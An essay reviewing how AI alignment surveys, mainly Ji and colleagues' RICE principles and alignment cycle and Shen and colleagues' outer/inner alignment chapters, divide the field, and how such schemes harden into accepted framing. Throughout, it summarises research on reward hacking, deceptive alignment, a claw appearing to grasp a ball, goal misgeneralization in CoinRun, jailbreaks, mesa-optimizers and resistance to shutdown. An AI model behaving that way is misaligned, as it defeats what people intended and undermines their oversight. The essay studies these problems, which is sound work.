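# How surveys of AI alignment classify the field, and what their schemes fix in place

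## What alignment surveys are and what a classification does

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give true answers to questions about medicines. In training, the company rewards answers that people rate highly, but people sometimes rate a confident, agreeable answer above a correct one. The chatbot may learn to please its raters and, though fluent and knowledgeable, still not do what the company wanted. Alignment researchers work on this problem in present systems and in more capable ones that people might find hard to correct.

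The field is young, and its researchers have not agreed on how to divide it. Many newcomers first meet it through a survey, or review article, which summarises and arranges other people's research and reports few or no new results. A survey groups this research under a set of headings, called its scheme, from which newcomers learn what the parts of the field are. One scheme uses four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Another sorts failures by whether they lie in the objective that designers specify or in the one that the system ends up pursuing. Such choices may matter beyond the survey if later writers treat the headings as the natural divisions of the subject.

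### Basic terms

Four terms recur. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: developers collect the feedback, train a separate "reward model" on it, and adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified objective without doing what the designers intended. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) explains that it arises because rewards that are easy to measure often capture only part of what people want.

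Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on a correct objective remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the end often ran to the end even after experimenters moved the coin.

Interpretability covers methods for understanding what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's components, while others try to explain single decisions in terms that a doctor, for example, could follow.

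Writers define "alignment" in different ways. Ji and colleagues define it as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Shen and colleagues found no consensus on a definition, and noted that writers use "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably. They quote the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, and object that this is too general because almost all models try to do what their creators want. Much of the debate in the field is about whether they do. Other writers define alignment by listing the problems it should solve.

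The term "alignment" is still used loosely. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) is a survey of language-processing research in which annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align models with. They started with 25 labels and were instructed to write "underspecified" where an abstract did not make the target clear. This looseness affects classification because a survey's definition of alignment limits what its writers look for.

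### Why newcomers depend on surveys

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) tried to collect the alignment literature and found it scattered across many places. They gathered 707 papers from arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that have not necessarily been peer reviewed), and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, as well as blogs, reports and talks. They also collected about 28,250 posts from LessWrong, a broader forum on reasoning and AI, as a baseline rather than as alignment research. They attributed the scatter to researchers using different media to exchange ideas faster, which they said makes the field hard for young researchers to enter.

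The surveys' footnotes show how scattered the sources are. Shen and colleagues, who work at a university, cite the Alignment Forum's topic pages for several core concepts. Ji and colleagues cite a post on OpenAI's website for details of one of the company's research projects.

The alignment literature is also growing. According to Shen and colleagues, who draw on Kirchner and colleagues' data, it grew from fewer than 20 papers a year to over 400 by 2017. By 2026, annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* had read 790 titles and abstracts from a single archive, the ACL Anthology of computational linguistics, and judged 497 of them to be about alignment.

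Some surveys directly address beginners, who are the readers least able to notice what a classification scheme leaves out. Ji and colleagues set out to write a "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly" review, and they also run a website with tutorials and paper collections.

### Narrative surveys and systematic reviews

In a narrative survey, the authors choose the works and headings by their own judgement. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*, a guide for readers of medical research, calls this kind of survey an expert's subjective overview, based on selected literature without documented selection criteria. In a systematic review, the authors set a method in advance and state it, including their search terms and their rules for including or excluding works.

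*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists what a systematic review should report. The list includes the inclusion and exclusion criteria, how the studies were grouped, every database and website searched, the date each was last searched, and the full search strategy. A review should also state how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. Page and colleagues wrote the checklist mainly for reviews of health interventions, and they warn against using it to grade a review's quality. For a survey of AI research, it is best read as a list of what a reader would need to repeat the selection.

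By that standard the two broad surveys above look narrative. Both describe themselves as comprehensive, but neither table of contents includes a section on search or selection. Other alignment reviews do state their selection rules. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, for example, kept 281 of 497 alignment papers because they dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

*Position* (2024), a review of two-way alignment between people and AI systems, draws on a far larger collection of 34,190 papers, published between 2019 and January 2024 in named human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning venues, excluding workshops. The researchers then searched two AI ethics conferences and added a heading, regulation and policy, that had not come out of the original collection. Regulation's place in the scheme therefore depended on where they searched, which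 readers can see only because the researchers recorded their steps.

The main argument for stating a method is that authors' prior beliefs can otherwise shape which studies they discuss and how much weight each one gets. Bethiun, Ananth and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature*, where they discuss reviews that don't have to report a search strategy or inclusion criteria.

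Others think the contrast is unfair to narrative reviews. Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, argue that the two forms serve different purposes, since systematic reviews summarise data on narrow questions while narrative reviews interpret and criticise. They concede that a narrative reviewer may cherry-pick, but reply that a good one selects sources by judging what matters, and that a search protocol cannot determine which questions are worth asking.

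Their strongest evidence comes from medicine. One of the three had reviewed research on telehealth for heart failure and found seven reviews of systematic reviews, 32 systematic reviews and six very large trials. Almost all of them concluded that the same narrow question needed more research. An interpretive reading found issues that researchers had neglected in the meantime, including patients' differing priorities and the organisational difficulty of introducing such programmes. This is a single case, reported by someone who practises the method being defended, but it is evidence against the idea that explicit search rules keep a literature from settling on one framing.

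A survey's search rules also do little to explain its headings. Bethiun and colleagues cite an analysis of public health reviews that used systematic searches but combined their findings in prose. It found that 95% of them did not describe how they combined the findings. Greenhalgh and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of review "fuzzy and contested". Knowing which kind a survey is helps when studying its scheme, but a systematic search does not make the classification neutral.

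### What a classification does

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied schemes for classifying diseases, nursing work and, in apartheid South Africa, people by race. They define a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things so that they can do some kind of work. An ideal system follows consistent principles, has boxes that do not overlap, and has a place for everything in its domain. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could.

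The categories in a classification can overlap. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, both defined earlier, can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless occasionally gives a harmful answer. If that answer would have earned a low reward, the model seems to have learned the wrong goal from a sound objective, which is goal misgeneralization. If it would have earned a high reward, perhaps because raters had an incentive to give high marks to whatever looked helpful, the same behaviour counts as reward hacking. Someone observing the behaviour may not know enough about the rating process to tell which label applies.

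A scheme also affects what people can see. Bowker and Star studied a team at the University of Iowa that listed 336 nursing interventions because medical records left out much of nurses' work. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse told them. The list let hospitals compare and cost the work, but also monitor it more closely, and some of what nurses do, such as using humour with a patient, fitted the format badly. Bowker and Star argue that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They do not think this is bad in itself, since nobody can classify without doing it. Anything that fits no category goes into a residual one, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", or is left out of the record.

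People who use a classification eventually stop noticing that anyone made these choices. The original International Classification of Diseases had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the day. Bowker and Star call the forgetting of such origins naturalization. People treat a naturalized category like a light switch, wondering where it is but never why it exists. The effect grows when several communities take the same category for granted, because each treats the others' acceptance as confirmation.

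The parallel with alignment surveys has limits. A government or an insurer backed several of the schemes in the book, but nobody has to file a paper under a survey's headings. People can also use categories without believing in them. Bowker and Star mention psychiatrists who frequently doubt the categories of the standard diagnostic manual but still use its language with colleagues and accounting departments. So whether an alignment survey has had any such effect is an open question that has to be settled case by case.

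### Three signs and three questions

To say that a survey fixes a framing is to say that its headings become the ones other people think with. Nobody can observe that directly, but it should leave three signs in what people write afterwards:

1. Later texts repeat the survey's headings.
2. They drop its authors' names and caveats.
3. Work that had no heading in the survey goes unmentioned in them.

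Repetition is the easiest of these to check but the weakest evidence. Two texts may share a heading because both took it from an older source, so a distinctive new term such as the acronym RICE is better evidence of borrowing than a pair of terms already in use when the survey appeared.

The loss of attribution and caveats comes closest to what Bowker and Star mean by naturalization. A course that teaches "the four principles of alignment" rather than "four principles proposed by Ji and colleagues" makes a proposal sound like a fact about the field. Comparing the later passage with the original shows whether the attribution and any reservations were kept. Short texts omit caveats for lack of room, so a missing caveat is stronger evidence of naturalization in a textbook than on a slide.

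Omission is the hardest of the three signs to interpret. A writer may leave out a line of research because it was obscure or outside the subject, without being influenced by any survey. The omission becomes informative when other surveys from the same years included the work. Even then, all three signs together would show only that a framing had spread. Showing that it changed what researchers worked on would require evidence about the research itself.

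All of this depends on first knowing what the survey contained. That means asking three questions about every scheme: whose vocabulary it adopts, what it leaves out, and what its authors said about its limits. The vocabulary may come from an older source, which then deserves the credit for a heading. The omissions show where to look for gaps in later work. Later writers can be faulted for dropping a caveat only if the survey included it.

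## The four principles of Ji and colleagues and their alignment cycle

Ji and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers, most of them at Peking University, classify alignment twice in the same survey. Their four RICE principles describe what an aligned system should be like, and their four-part "alignment cycle" divides up the work of building and checking such a system. RICE comes first in the abstract and is easier to remember, but the chapters follow the cycle. Anyone studying the survey's vocabulary, omissions and stated limits therefore has to look at both.

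### Where the four principles come from

Robustness means that a system keeps working as it should in varied conditions and under deliberate attack. Ji and colleagues give the example of a language model that ought to refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes defeat the refusal with a "jailbreak", a prompt written for that purpose, but a robust model would still refuse. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers had long studied how models fail on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, and most of the works the survey cites on robustness belong to that research. Ji and colleagues add a requirement more specific to alignment, that the system's objective, as well as its skills, should hold up in new conditions. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but failed this requirement.

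Interpretability requires that people can understand a system's inner reasoning. Ji and colleagues argue that testing behaviour may not be enough, because a system might answer dishonestly or mislead its supervisors about its aims, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They suggest building tools to examine the concepts and mechanisms inside a neural network, an established line of work in machine learning. They also suggest trying to make the system itself honest, so that it neither conceals nor manipulates. Including honesty makes the principle broader than the usual meaning of interpretability, because honesty is a trait of the system and not a method for looking inside it.

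Controllability means that people can oversee a system, direct it and step in when it goes wrong. Ji and colleagues concentrate here on scalable oversight and corrigibility. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. A corrigible system does not resist when people shut it down or change its objective. They cite a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which set out the problem of corrigibility mathematically, and a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the "off-switch game", a model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off. Of the four principles, this one draws most on the work of researchers who were already worried about losing control of advanced AI.

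Ethicality means that a system upholds "universally acknowledged norms and values" in its decisions and actions. Bias against particular groups or harm to individuals would violate it. Some of the vocabulary comes from fairness research, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, which found that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Some also comes from machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral values into AI systems. Its researchers began with symbolic and statistical systems in the 2000s and later turned to large datasets and language models.

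The definition of ethicality is complicated by a point Ji and colleagues make elsewhere in the survey, that universally consistent human values may not exist. They cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard of value. They answer that some values recur across cultures, citing ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified through questionnaires in 20 countries, but add that such studies are products of their time and may not hold everywhere. The scheme therefore includes a heading for moral standards without specifying which standards an aligned system would have to meet.

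The four principles are also of different kinds. Ji and colleagues already include human values in their definition of alignment, so ethicality repeats half of it. Interpretability is closer to a means of checking alignment, since an opaque system could still do what people want, though they would have less evidence that it did. Ji and colleagues allow for some of this when they call the principles "intermediate objectives in service of alignment" and not end goals. But they discuss how hard it is to say what human intentions are and then characterise the objectives of alignment by these four principles, without deriving them from the definition.

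The principles also overlap, and *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) provides an example. A system with an internal model of what its actions would cause could explain why it expected some action to endanger a human value, which would help people interpret it. The same model would hold information about how to bring about a desired effect, which bears on controllability, and knowing an action's effects is part of judging whether the action is right. A single capability would thus serve three of the four principles. This is a theoretical argument about systems that people might build, but it suggests why someone sorting papers by principle would often have to put one paper in several places.

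Ji and colleagues compare RICE with two earlier lists of desirable properties. The first, FATE, stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. They see it as a set of high-level qualities for AI systems that coexist with people, whereas they want RICE to reflect the standpoint of the people who design and govern these systems and have to align them. The second, "helpful, honest and harmless", comes from a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic. Ji and colleagues consider it a narrower standard of safety and say that RICE adds dimensions including controllability and robustness.

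Fairness fits under ethicality and transparency roughly under interpretability, but none of the four RICE principles covers accountability, meaning who answers for the harm a system does. Helpfulness has no clear counterpart either, apart from the requirement that people can direct the system. A chatbot might satisfy all four principles perfectly and still be of little use. Leaving helpfulness out may be sensible in a scheme about safety, but it fits less well with a definition of alignment as doing what people intend.

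### The alignment cycle

The second scheme is based on what developers and others do. Ji and colleagues divide this work into two halves, each with two parts. Forward alignment trains a system to be aligned, and backward alignment gathers evidence about whether it is aligned and governs its use.

Learning from feedback is the first part of forward alignment. People, other AI systems or both give a system feedback on how well it is doing, and the system learns either directly from this feedback or from a model of it, such as the reward model in RLHF. Ji and colleagues distinguish four forms of feedback: labels on data, numerical rewards, demonstrations and comparisons between outputs. Each has weaknesses. To show a weakness of comparisons, they borrow an example in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. B yields 4 on average, but A wins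 most comparisons, so a system that learns from them may come to favour A. The chapter ends with scalable oversight, which includes proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

Forward alignment also includes learning under distribution shift, where the conditions a system meets after training differ from its training data. Some remedies change the training procedure. In distributionally robust optimization, for example, developers measure a model's error r_e(θ) in each of several environments e, then choose the model's parameters θ to minimize the largest error, max_e r_e(θ), so that good results in one environment cannot offset bad results in another. Others change the data. Adversarial training, for example, adds inputs designed to make the model fail, so that it can learn to handle them.

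Backward alignment begins with assurance, which means measuring and verifying how aligned a system is. It includes safety tests, interpretability, checks on whether a system respects human values, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The fourth part is governance, the making and enforcing of rules. Ji and colleagues include it because assurance alone cannot account for the complexities of the real world. They describe the roles of governments, of industry and AI laboratories, and of third parties such as auditors and universities, and then discuss international coordination and whether developers should release powerful models openly.

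The process is a cycle because the results of backward alignment become objectives for the next round of training. In the earlier example of the chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the developers train it on people's ratings and add some unusual or hostile questions to the training data. Testers then find that it recommends dangerous doses when a user claims to be a nurse, and an outside auditor insists on a fix before release. The developers add that fix to their objectives for the next round.

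The two halves of the cycle also overlap. Ji and colleagues say that assurance takes place before, during and after training, and they point out that red teaming is a key part of adversarial training and that interpretability can help people give feedback. This overlap is less of a problem, because an engineer can usually say whether a piece of work trains a model or tests one, even when the same technique serves both purposes.

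Ji and colleagues say they designed the cycle so that each part would match particular practices at particular stages of a system's life, point to specific research directions rather than general themes, and reflect recent developments. They also meant it to improve on the split between outer and inner alignment, which they consider ambiguous. By these standards, RICE would have been a poor way to organize the survey, because its four principles are general themes.

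### How the chapters relate to the principles

The table of contents confirms this. The four main chapters carry the names of the four parts of the cycle, and of the RICE terms only "interpretability" appears as a heading within them. Ji and colleagues say in their introduction that objectives and areas of work are "not in one-to-one correspondence", because an area often serves several objectives and an objective often draws on several areas. Their discussion links each principle to work in the following places:

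| Principle | Where the related work appears |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Mainly adversarial training and similar methods, under distribution shift; also red teaming, under assurance |
| Interpretability | A section of its own, under assurance |
| Controllability | Scalable oversight, under learning from feedback; mathematical work on corrigibility, in the introduction |
| Ethicality | Fairness and machine ethics, in the introduction; moral datasets and formal ethics, under assurance; topics involving human values in all four chapters |

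Where a survey puts cooperative AI, the research on getting AI systems to cooperate with each other and with people, depends heavily on its scheme. Ji and colleagues put the training methods under distribution shift, because a system trained by itself meets new conditions once other agents are present. They put the game theory of cooperation under assurance, in the section on verifying human values, so someone who reads only the chapter on distribution shift will miss it. They separate the two because training methods mostly develop the ability to coordinate, as in a team of football robots, while game theory deals with incentives, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A survey arranged by RICE would probably have kept them together, because Ji and colleagues discuss cooperative AI as one of three themes in their overview of human values.

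Calling a lack of cooperation a distribution shift is defensible, since other agents change what a system encounters. But the description also fits almost any situation that developers left out of training. Ji and colleagues may have chosen it partly because they needed a chapter for the topic.

### Counting the circles

Ji and colleagues do connect the two schemes, in a table that lists 24 research directions and methods by their place in the cycle and marks which of the four principles each one serves. A filled circle stands for a primary objective and an unfilled circle for a secondary one. The 24 rows and four columns give 96 cells, which divide as follows:

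| Part of the table | Rows | Primary | Secondary | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The other three areas | 19 | 22 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 24 | 42 | 18 | 36 |

Outside governance, the principles do separate the methods to some extent. The 19 rows have 22 primary marks, little more than one each, and almost half of their cells are blank. The table can therefore show that a method aims mainly at one objective and contributes to another. The row for reinforcement learning and imitation learning has no primary mark, only a secondary one under controllability. These are general techniques for training capable agents, whatever the goal, and Ji and colleagues introduce them as background to RLHF. The table thus shows that alignment is not the main purpose of some methods in an alignment survey.

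Every cell in the governance rows has a filled circle. Rules about the open release of models, third-party auditing and international agreements all receive the same four marks, so RICE does not separate one kind of governance work from another. Someone who knew only the four principles also could not guess that the survey covers governance.

Filling all four circles in these rows can be correct, because the table shows which objectives each kind of work aims at, and a regulator may well require a system to be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. Ji and colleagues never said that the principles would divide up the research, and they acknowledged that the two schemes do not match. These rows are a problem only when someone uses RICE to classify the research.

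At least one later survey describes it in that way. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) credits Ji and colleagues with wide coverage and says they classified alignment's research problems into robustness, interpretability, control and ethics. This turns properties of a system into types of research. It also leaves no obvious place for governance, which is one of the four main chapters of Ji and colleagues' survey. Their abstract may have encouraged this reading, since it says the principles guided their outline of the field.

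Governance supplies 20 of the 42 primary marks, or 48%, from 21% of the rows, but this share depends on how finely the authors divided the subject. If they had given governance a single row, it would have supplied 4 of 26 marks. The circles also don't measure how much attention governance gets. In the first version, the governance chapter takes up about five of the 37 pages in the four main chapters, compared with about 13 for learning from feedback. All of the governance entries are identical, and that does not depend on the number of rows.

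### Misuse, races and theory at the edge

In the October 2023 version of their survey, Ji and colleagues discuss malicious use in a section called "AI Safety beyond Alignment". They argue that a system which behaves as a malicious user intends is aligned with that user, even if it is dangerous to everyone else. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen, this would be a failure of safety but not of alignment.

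The argument is hard to reconcile with their principles. Under robustness they say that an aligned language model should refuse requests to behave harmfully, and under ethicality that an aligned system avoids harming people. By either principle, a model that helped the terrorists would be misaligned. The disagreement is about whose intentions count. They acknowledge that "human" can mean anyone from a single individual to all of humanity, but they seem to use different meanings in their principles and their boundary.

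In a later version of the survey, Ji and colleagues soften their claim that malicious use "should not" count as a failure of alignment to "might not". They place malicious use on the boundary of alignment instead of beyond it, and describe it as alignment with a person of bad intentions but not with universally held values. They add that the line between AI alignment and AI safety is gradually blurring. The revised account is clearer, and it shows that they could draw the boundary differently without changing the four principles.

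The same section covers races between developers. A company may fear that rivals will overtake it while it tests its systems carefully. If every company reasons this way, each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Ji and colleagues treat this as a cause of risk other than misalignment and give it only a paragraph, drawing on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In their governance chapter, however, they suggest that agreement between countries could defuse an arms race and that an industry-wide agreement could prevent hasty development. The scheme therefore includes remedies for a problem that it places at the edge of the field or outside it.

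Agent foundations receives even less space. Researchers in this area try to give a rigorous mathematical account of what an agent is. They study questions such as how an agent should make decisions and handle uncertainty about logical facts, and how it can reason about a world that includes itself. Ji and colleagues mention the subject in a few lines of their introduction, in an overview of theoretical research, but give it no chapter and no row in the table. This is probably because the parts of the cycle correspond to stages in the life of a system. Research into what kind of thing people should be building does not belong to any of these stages.

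Corrigibility suffers from the same arrangement. Ji and colleagues make it one of the two main concerns of controllability, but much of the research they cite on it is mathematical and appears in the same overview. Scalable oversight, which lends itself to training experiments, has a long section with several subsections. The chapters therefore present controllability mainly as a question of supervising a system during training, and much less as a question of whether the system would let people switch it off.

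The later version of the survey includes a section, not listed in the first version's contents, on rethinking alignment from a "socio-technical" perspective, which covers the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. The section begins by acknowledging that the preceding chapters put AI systems at the centre of alignment. Ji and colleagues write there that current techniques such as RLHF blend people's preferences without distinguishing the values behind them, and that the main challenge in aligning a system with collective values is deciding which groups to include. In their conclusion they note that asking everyone is impractical because a third of the world's people have no internet access and so cannot take part in training. These are substantial objections to treating ethicality as a property that developers can give to a system, but they appear at the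 end of the governance chapter and in the conclusion, after the scheme has been set out.

### The authors' caveats and the case for their scheme

Immediately before introducing RICE, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that alignment has no universally accepted definition. They also explain why the phrase "human intentions" is unclear, using a distinction from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. A person's direct instruction may differ from the wish behind it, and both may differ from the preferences the person's behaviour reveals. Someone who asks the medicine chatbot for the strongest painkiller may want relief without side effects.

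In their conclusion, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of alignment are vague and disputed, and call their broad characterization of the field "an explicit choice". They warn that materials and frameworks can become outdated within a few years, because alignment's problems and methods change along with machine learning, and they commit to continual revision. A writer who presents RICE as the settled structure of the field therefore claims more than Ji and colleagues did.

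Ji and colleagues justify such a broad scheme by arguing that a shared goal, rather than a shared method, holds the field together. Researchers who analyse neural networks, design reward models or draft regulations may have little technical knowledge in common. Ji and colleagues think this diversity is useful, since competing approaches can exchange ideas and compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it also makes the field hard to enter. A beginner who started from any one method would see only a small part of it. The cycle lets that beginner place a new method by asking what it contributes to building or checking a system.

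Governance is the strongest part of this case. By making it one of four areas, Ji and colleagues tell newcomers that someone has to decide which tests are necessary, who runs them and what happens when a model fails. A survey limited to technical methods could leave them thinking that alignment is finished once a model passes its tests. RICE contributes less here, but it gives people from different backgrounds a common vocabulary. A fairness researcher and a specialist in adversarial attacks can both find their concerns among its four principles, which would be harder in a scheme built around reward models.

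The claim to breadth is somewhat too strong. Ji and colleagues write that they give a spotlight to "almost all major research agendas in this field", but they give agent foundations only a few lines. Even so, few readers would finish the survey thinking that alignment consists of RLHF. The risk is greater for people who read only the abstract. It contains the acronym, the four principles and the cycle, but the acknowledgement that the whole characterization was a choice comes in the conclusion, more than fifty pages later.

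## Outer and inner alignment, from a 2019 paper to the structure of a survey

Ji and colleagues built their alignment cycle partly to replace an older division of the field into two problems. Outer alignment is the match between what designers want and the objective they specify for training. Inner alignment is the match between the specified objective and the one the trained system pursues. The terms come from a 2019 paper about systems that its authors expected to appear mainly in the future. In 2023 Shen and colleagues used them as chapter titles in a survey of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

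### Three objectives and two gaps

Programmers train a neural network by choosing an objective and having a learning algorithm adjust the network until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls that algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. The paper warns that the trained network might also be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves fits this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

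"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls a network a mesa-optimizer if it has learned to search for options that score well by some criterion, and calls that criterion its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is the opposite of "meta", because the learned optimizer sits one level below the algorithm that produced it. Programmers specify the base objective, which is used to score the network in training, but they don't specify the mesa-objective. Training settles on one that led to good scores on the training examples, and it may differ from the base objective in ways those examples do not reveal. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

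*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people gave feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a robot claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball. This illustrates the outer gap because the system did what earned rewards, but people were rewarding the appearance of a grasp.

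For the inner gap, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned O_alt would navigate skilfully to the furniture, even though the programmers had specified exactly what they wanted.

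Why would a network learn to search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, and the environment contains N different situations, each needing its own strategy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x). Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore gets

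(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, more search is worth its cost as long as the next bit costs fewer than N bits to produce. The more varied the environment, the more it favours networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also acknowledges how little of this researchers could test at the time. According to the paper, mesa-optimization was likely mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. No precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and the tools for looking inside networks were too limited to show whether a given network was one. The paper also allows that nobody might need to solve the inner alignment problem if developers could stop mesa-optimizers from arising. Its original definition of the problem applies only to networks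 that have learned to search, a condition that later definitions often drop.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

Two years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the standard demonstration, the CoinRun experiment mentioned earlier. The agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. After the researchers moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin.

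On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward, so more training on those levels could not have taught the agent which goal its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues considered a third possibility, that the agent was heading for the tall wall beside the coin, but further tests better supported a simple tendency to move right.

The failure is easy to miss if a tester only counts coins, because an agent that doesn't pursue coins still runs into many of them. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

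When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin.

They also wanted to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has merely stopped working. For any observed sequence of actions τ, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

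The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of seeing τ from an agent pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards in proportion to their prior plausibility (η_agt). The second, p_dev(τ), is the same calculation for "devices", policies without a goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the test but still looks as if it is pursuing a goal, meaning that p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ).

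This definition concerns behaviour, whereas the 2019 definition of inner alignment concerns what happens inside the network. Langosco and colleagues did not show that their agent searches through plans, and learned habits, such as moving right and jumping over things, might produce the same behaviour. CoinRun is therefore an inner alignment failure in the broad sense of a mismatch between specified and pursued objectives, but it is not evidence that mesa-optimizers exist. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty by classifying goal misgeneralization as a kind of robustness failure.

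### How the terms became chapter titles

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal by outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness, and a proposal had to do well on all four. The competitiveness criteria were whether developers could carry out the training without losing their lead and whether the finished system would be useful enough to compete.

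Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the terms a larger role in a 2022 post and talk. Tufts University's website has an abstract of the talk, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, which divides research into two kinds. One develops components of an aligned system, such as outer and inner alignment. The other, which Krakovna called "enablers", makes that work easier, for example by improving interpretability or making progress on foundational questions.

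Shen and colleagues say their arrangement follows Krakovna's post. Their survey has chapters on outer alignment, inner alignment and mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network, followed by chapters on attacks and evaluation. Krakovna classifies interpretability as an enabler, but the survey puts it on the same level as outer and inner alignment, although Shen and colleagues write that it does not aim directly at alignment. The survey also has no chapter on foundational questions, which Krakovna's scheme includes, and it discusses theory only as a future direction near the end.

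Shen and colleagues present the result as common ground. They write that it is "widely acknowledged" that the key research agendas of alignment include outer alignment, inner alignment and interpretability, and they cite three works in support:

| Work | Author's workplace | Form | What it does with the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI | Preprint based on an Alignment Forum post | Uses outer and inner alignment as two of four tests for proposals; interpretability is a tool within some proposals |
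| Ngo and colleagues | OpenAI (Ngo) | Position paper | Names both problems in passing; sorts research into specification, goal misgeneralization, agent foundations and governance |
| Krakovna's overview | DeepMind | Online post and talk | Treats both as components and interpretability as an enabler |

The table describes a later version of Ngo's paper, which has two co-authors. Shen and colleagues cite the 2022 version, which they list under Ngo's name alone and which may have relied on the terms more heavily.

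Even so, these works cannot show wide acknowledgement. All three are overviews or arguments by researchers concerned with advanced AI, and none measured what other researchers thought. Only Krakovna's closely resembles the list that Shen and colleagues give. Hubinger warned readers not to treat the overview's versions of the proposals as canonical. Hubinger also left out approaches that did not try to build advanced AI with machine learning, such as global coordination against building it.

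The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, in which Shen and colleagues found no consensus even on what alignment means. They say they wrote the survey because earlier reviews of language-model alignment concentrated on outer alignment and often overlooked the other two subjects, which implies that people working on language models did not widely acknowledge all three agendas. The claim is more plausible as a description of the alignment community, whose ideas Shen and colleagues wanted to bring to language-model researchers. Their citations let a reader trace the terms to that community, but someone who remembers only the claim will mistake one group's classification for the whole field's.

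### What the split does to the survey

Outer alignment takes up about ten pages of the survey and inner alignment about four. The outer alignment chapter describes methods that companies and universities had already tried on language models, including RLHF, training on written principles, and debate between models.

RLHF belongs in this chapter because its reward model turns people's preferences into an objective that a computer can optimize. But the chapter also covers training the language model on that objective, and what the model learns from this training is a question of inner alignment. Shen and colleagues describe a penalty that developers add at this stage to keep the model close to its original version. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

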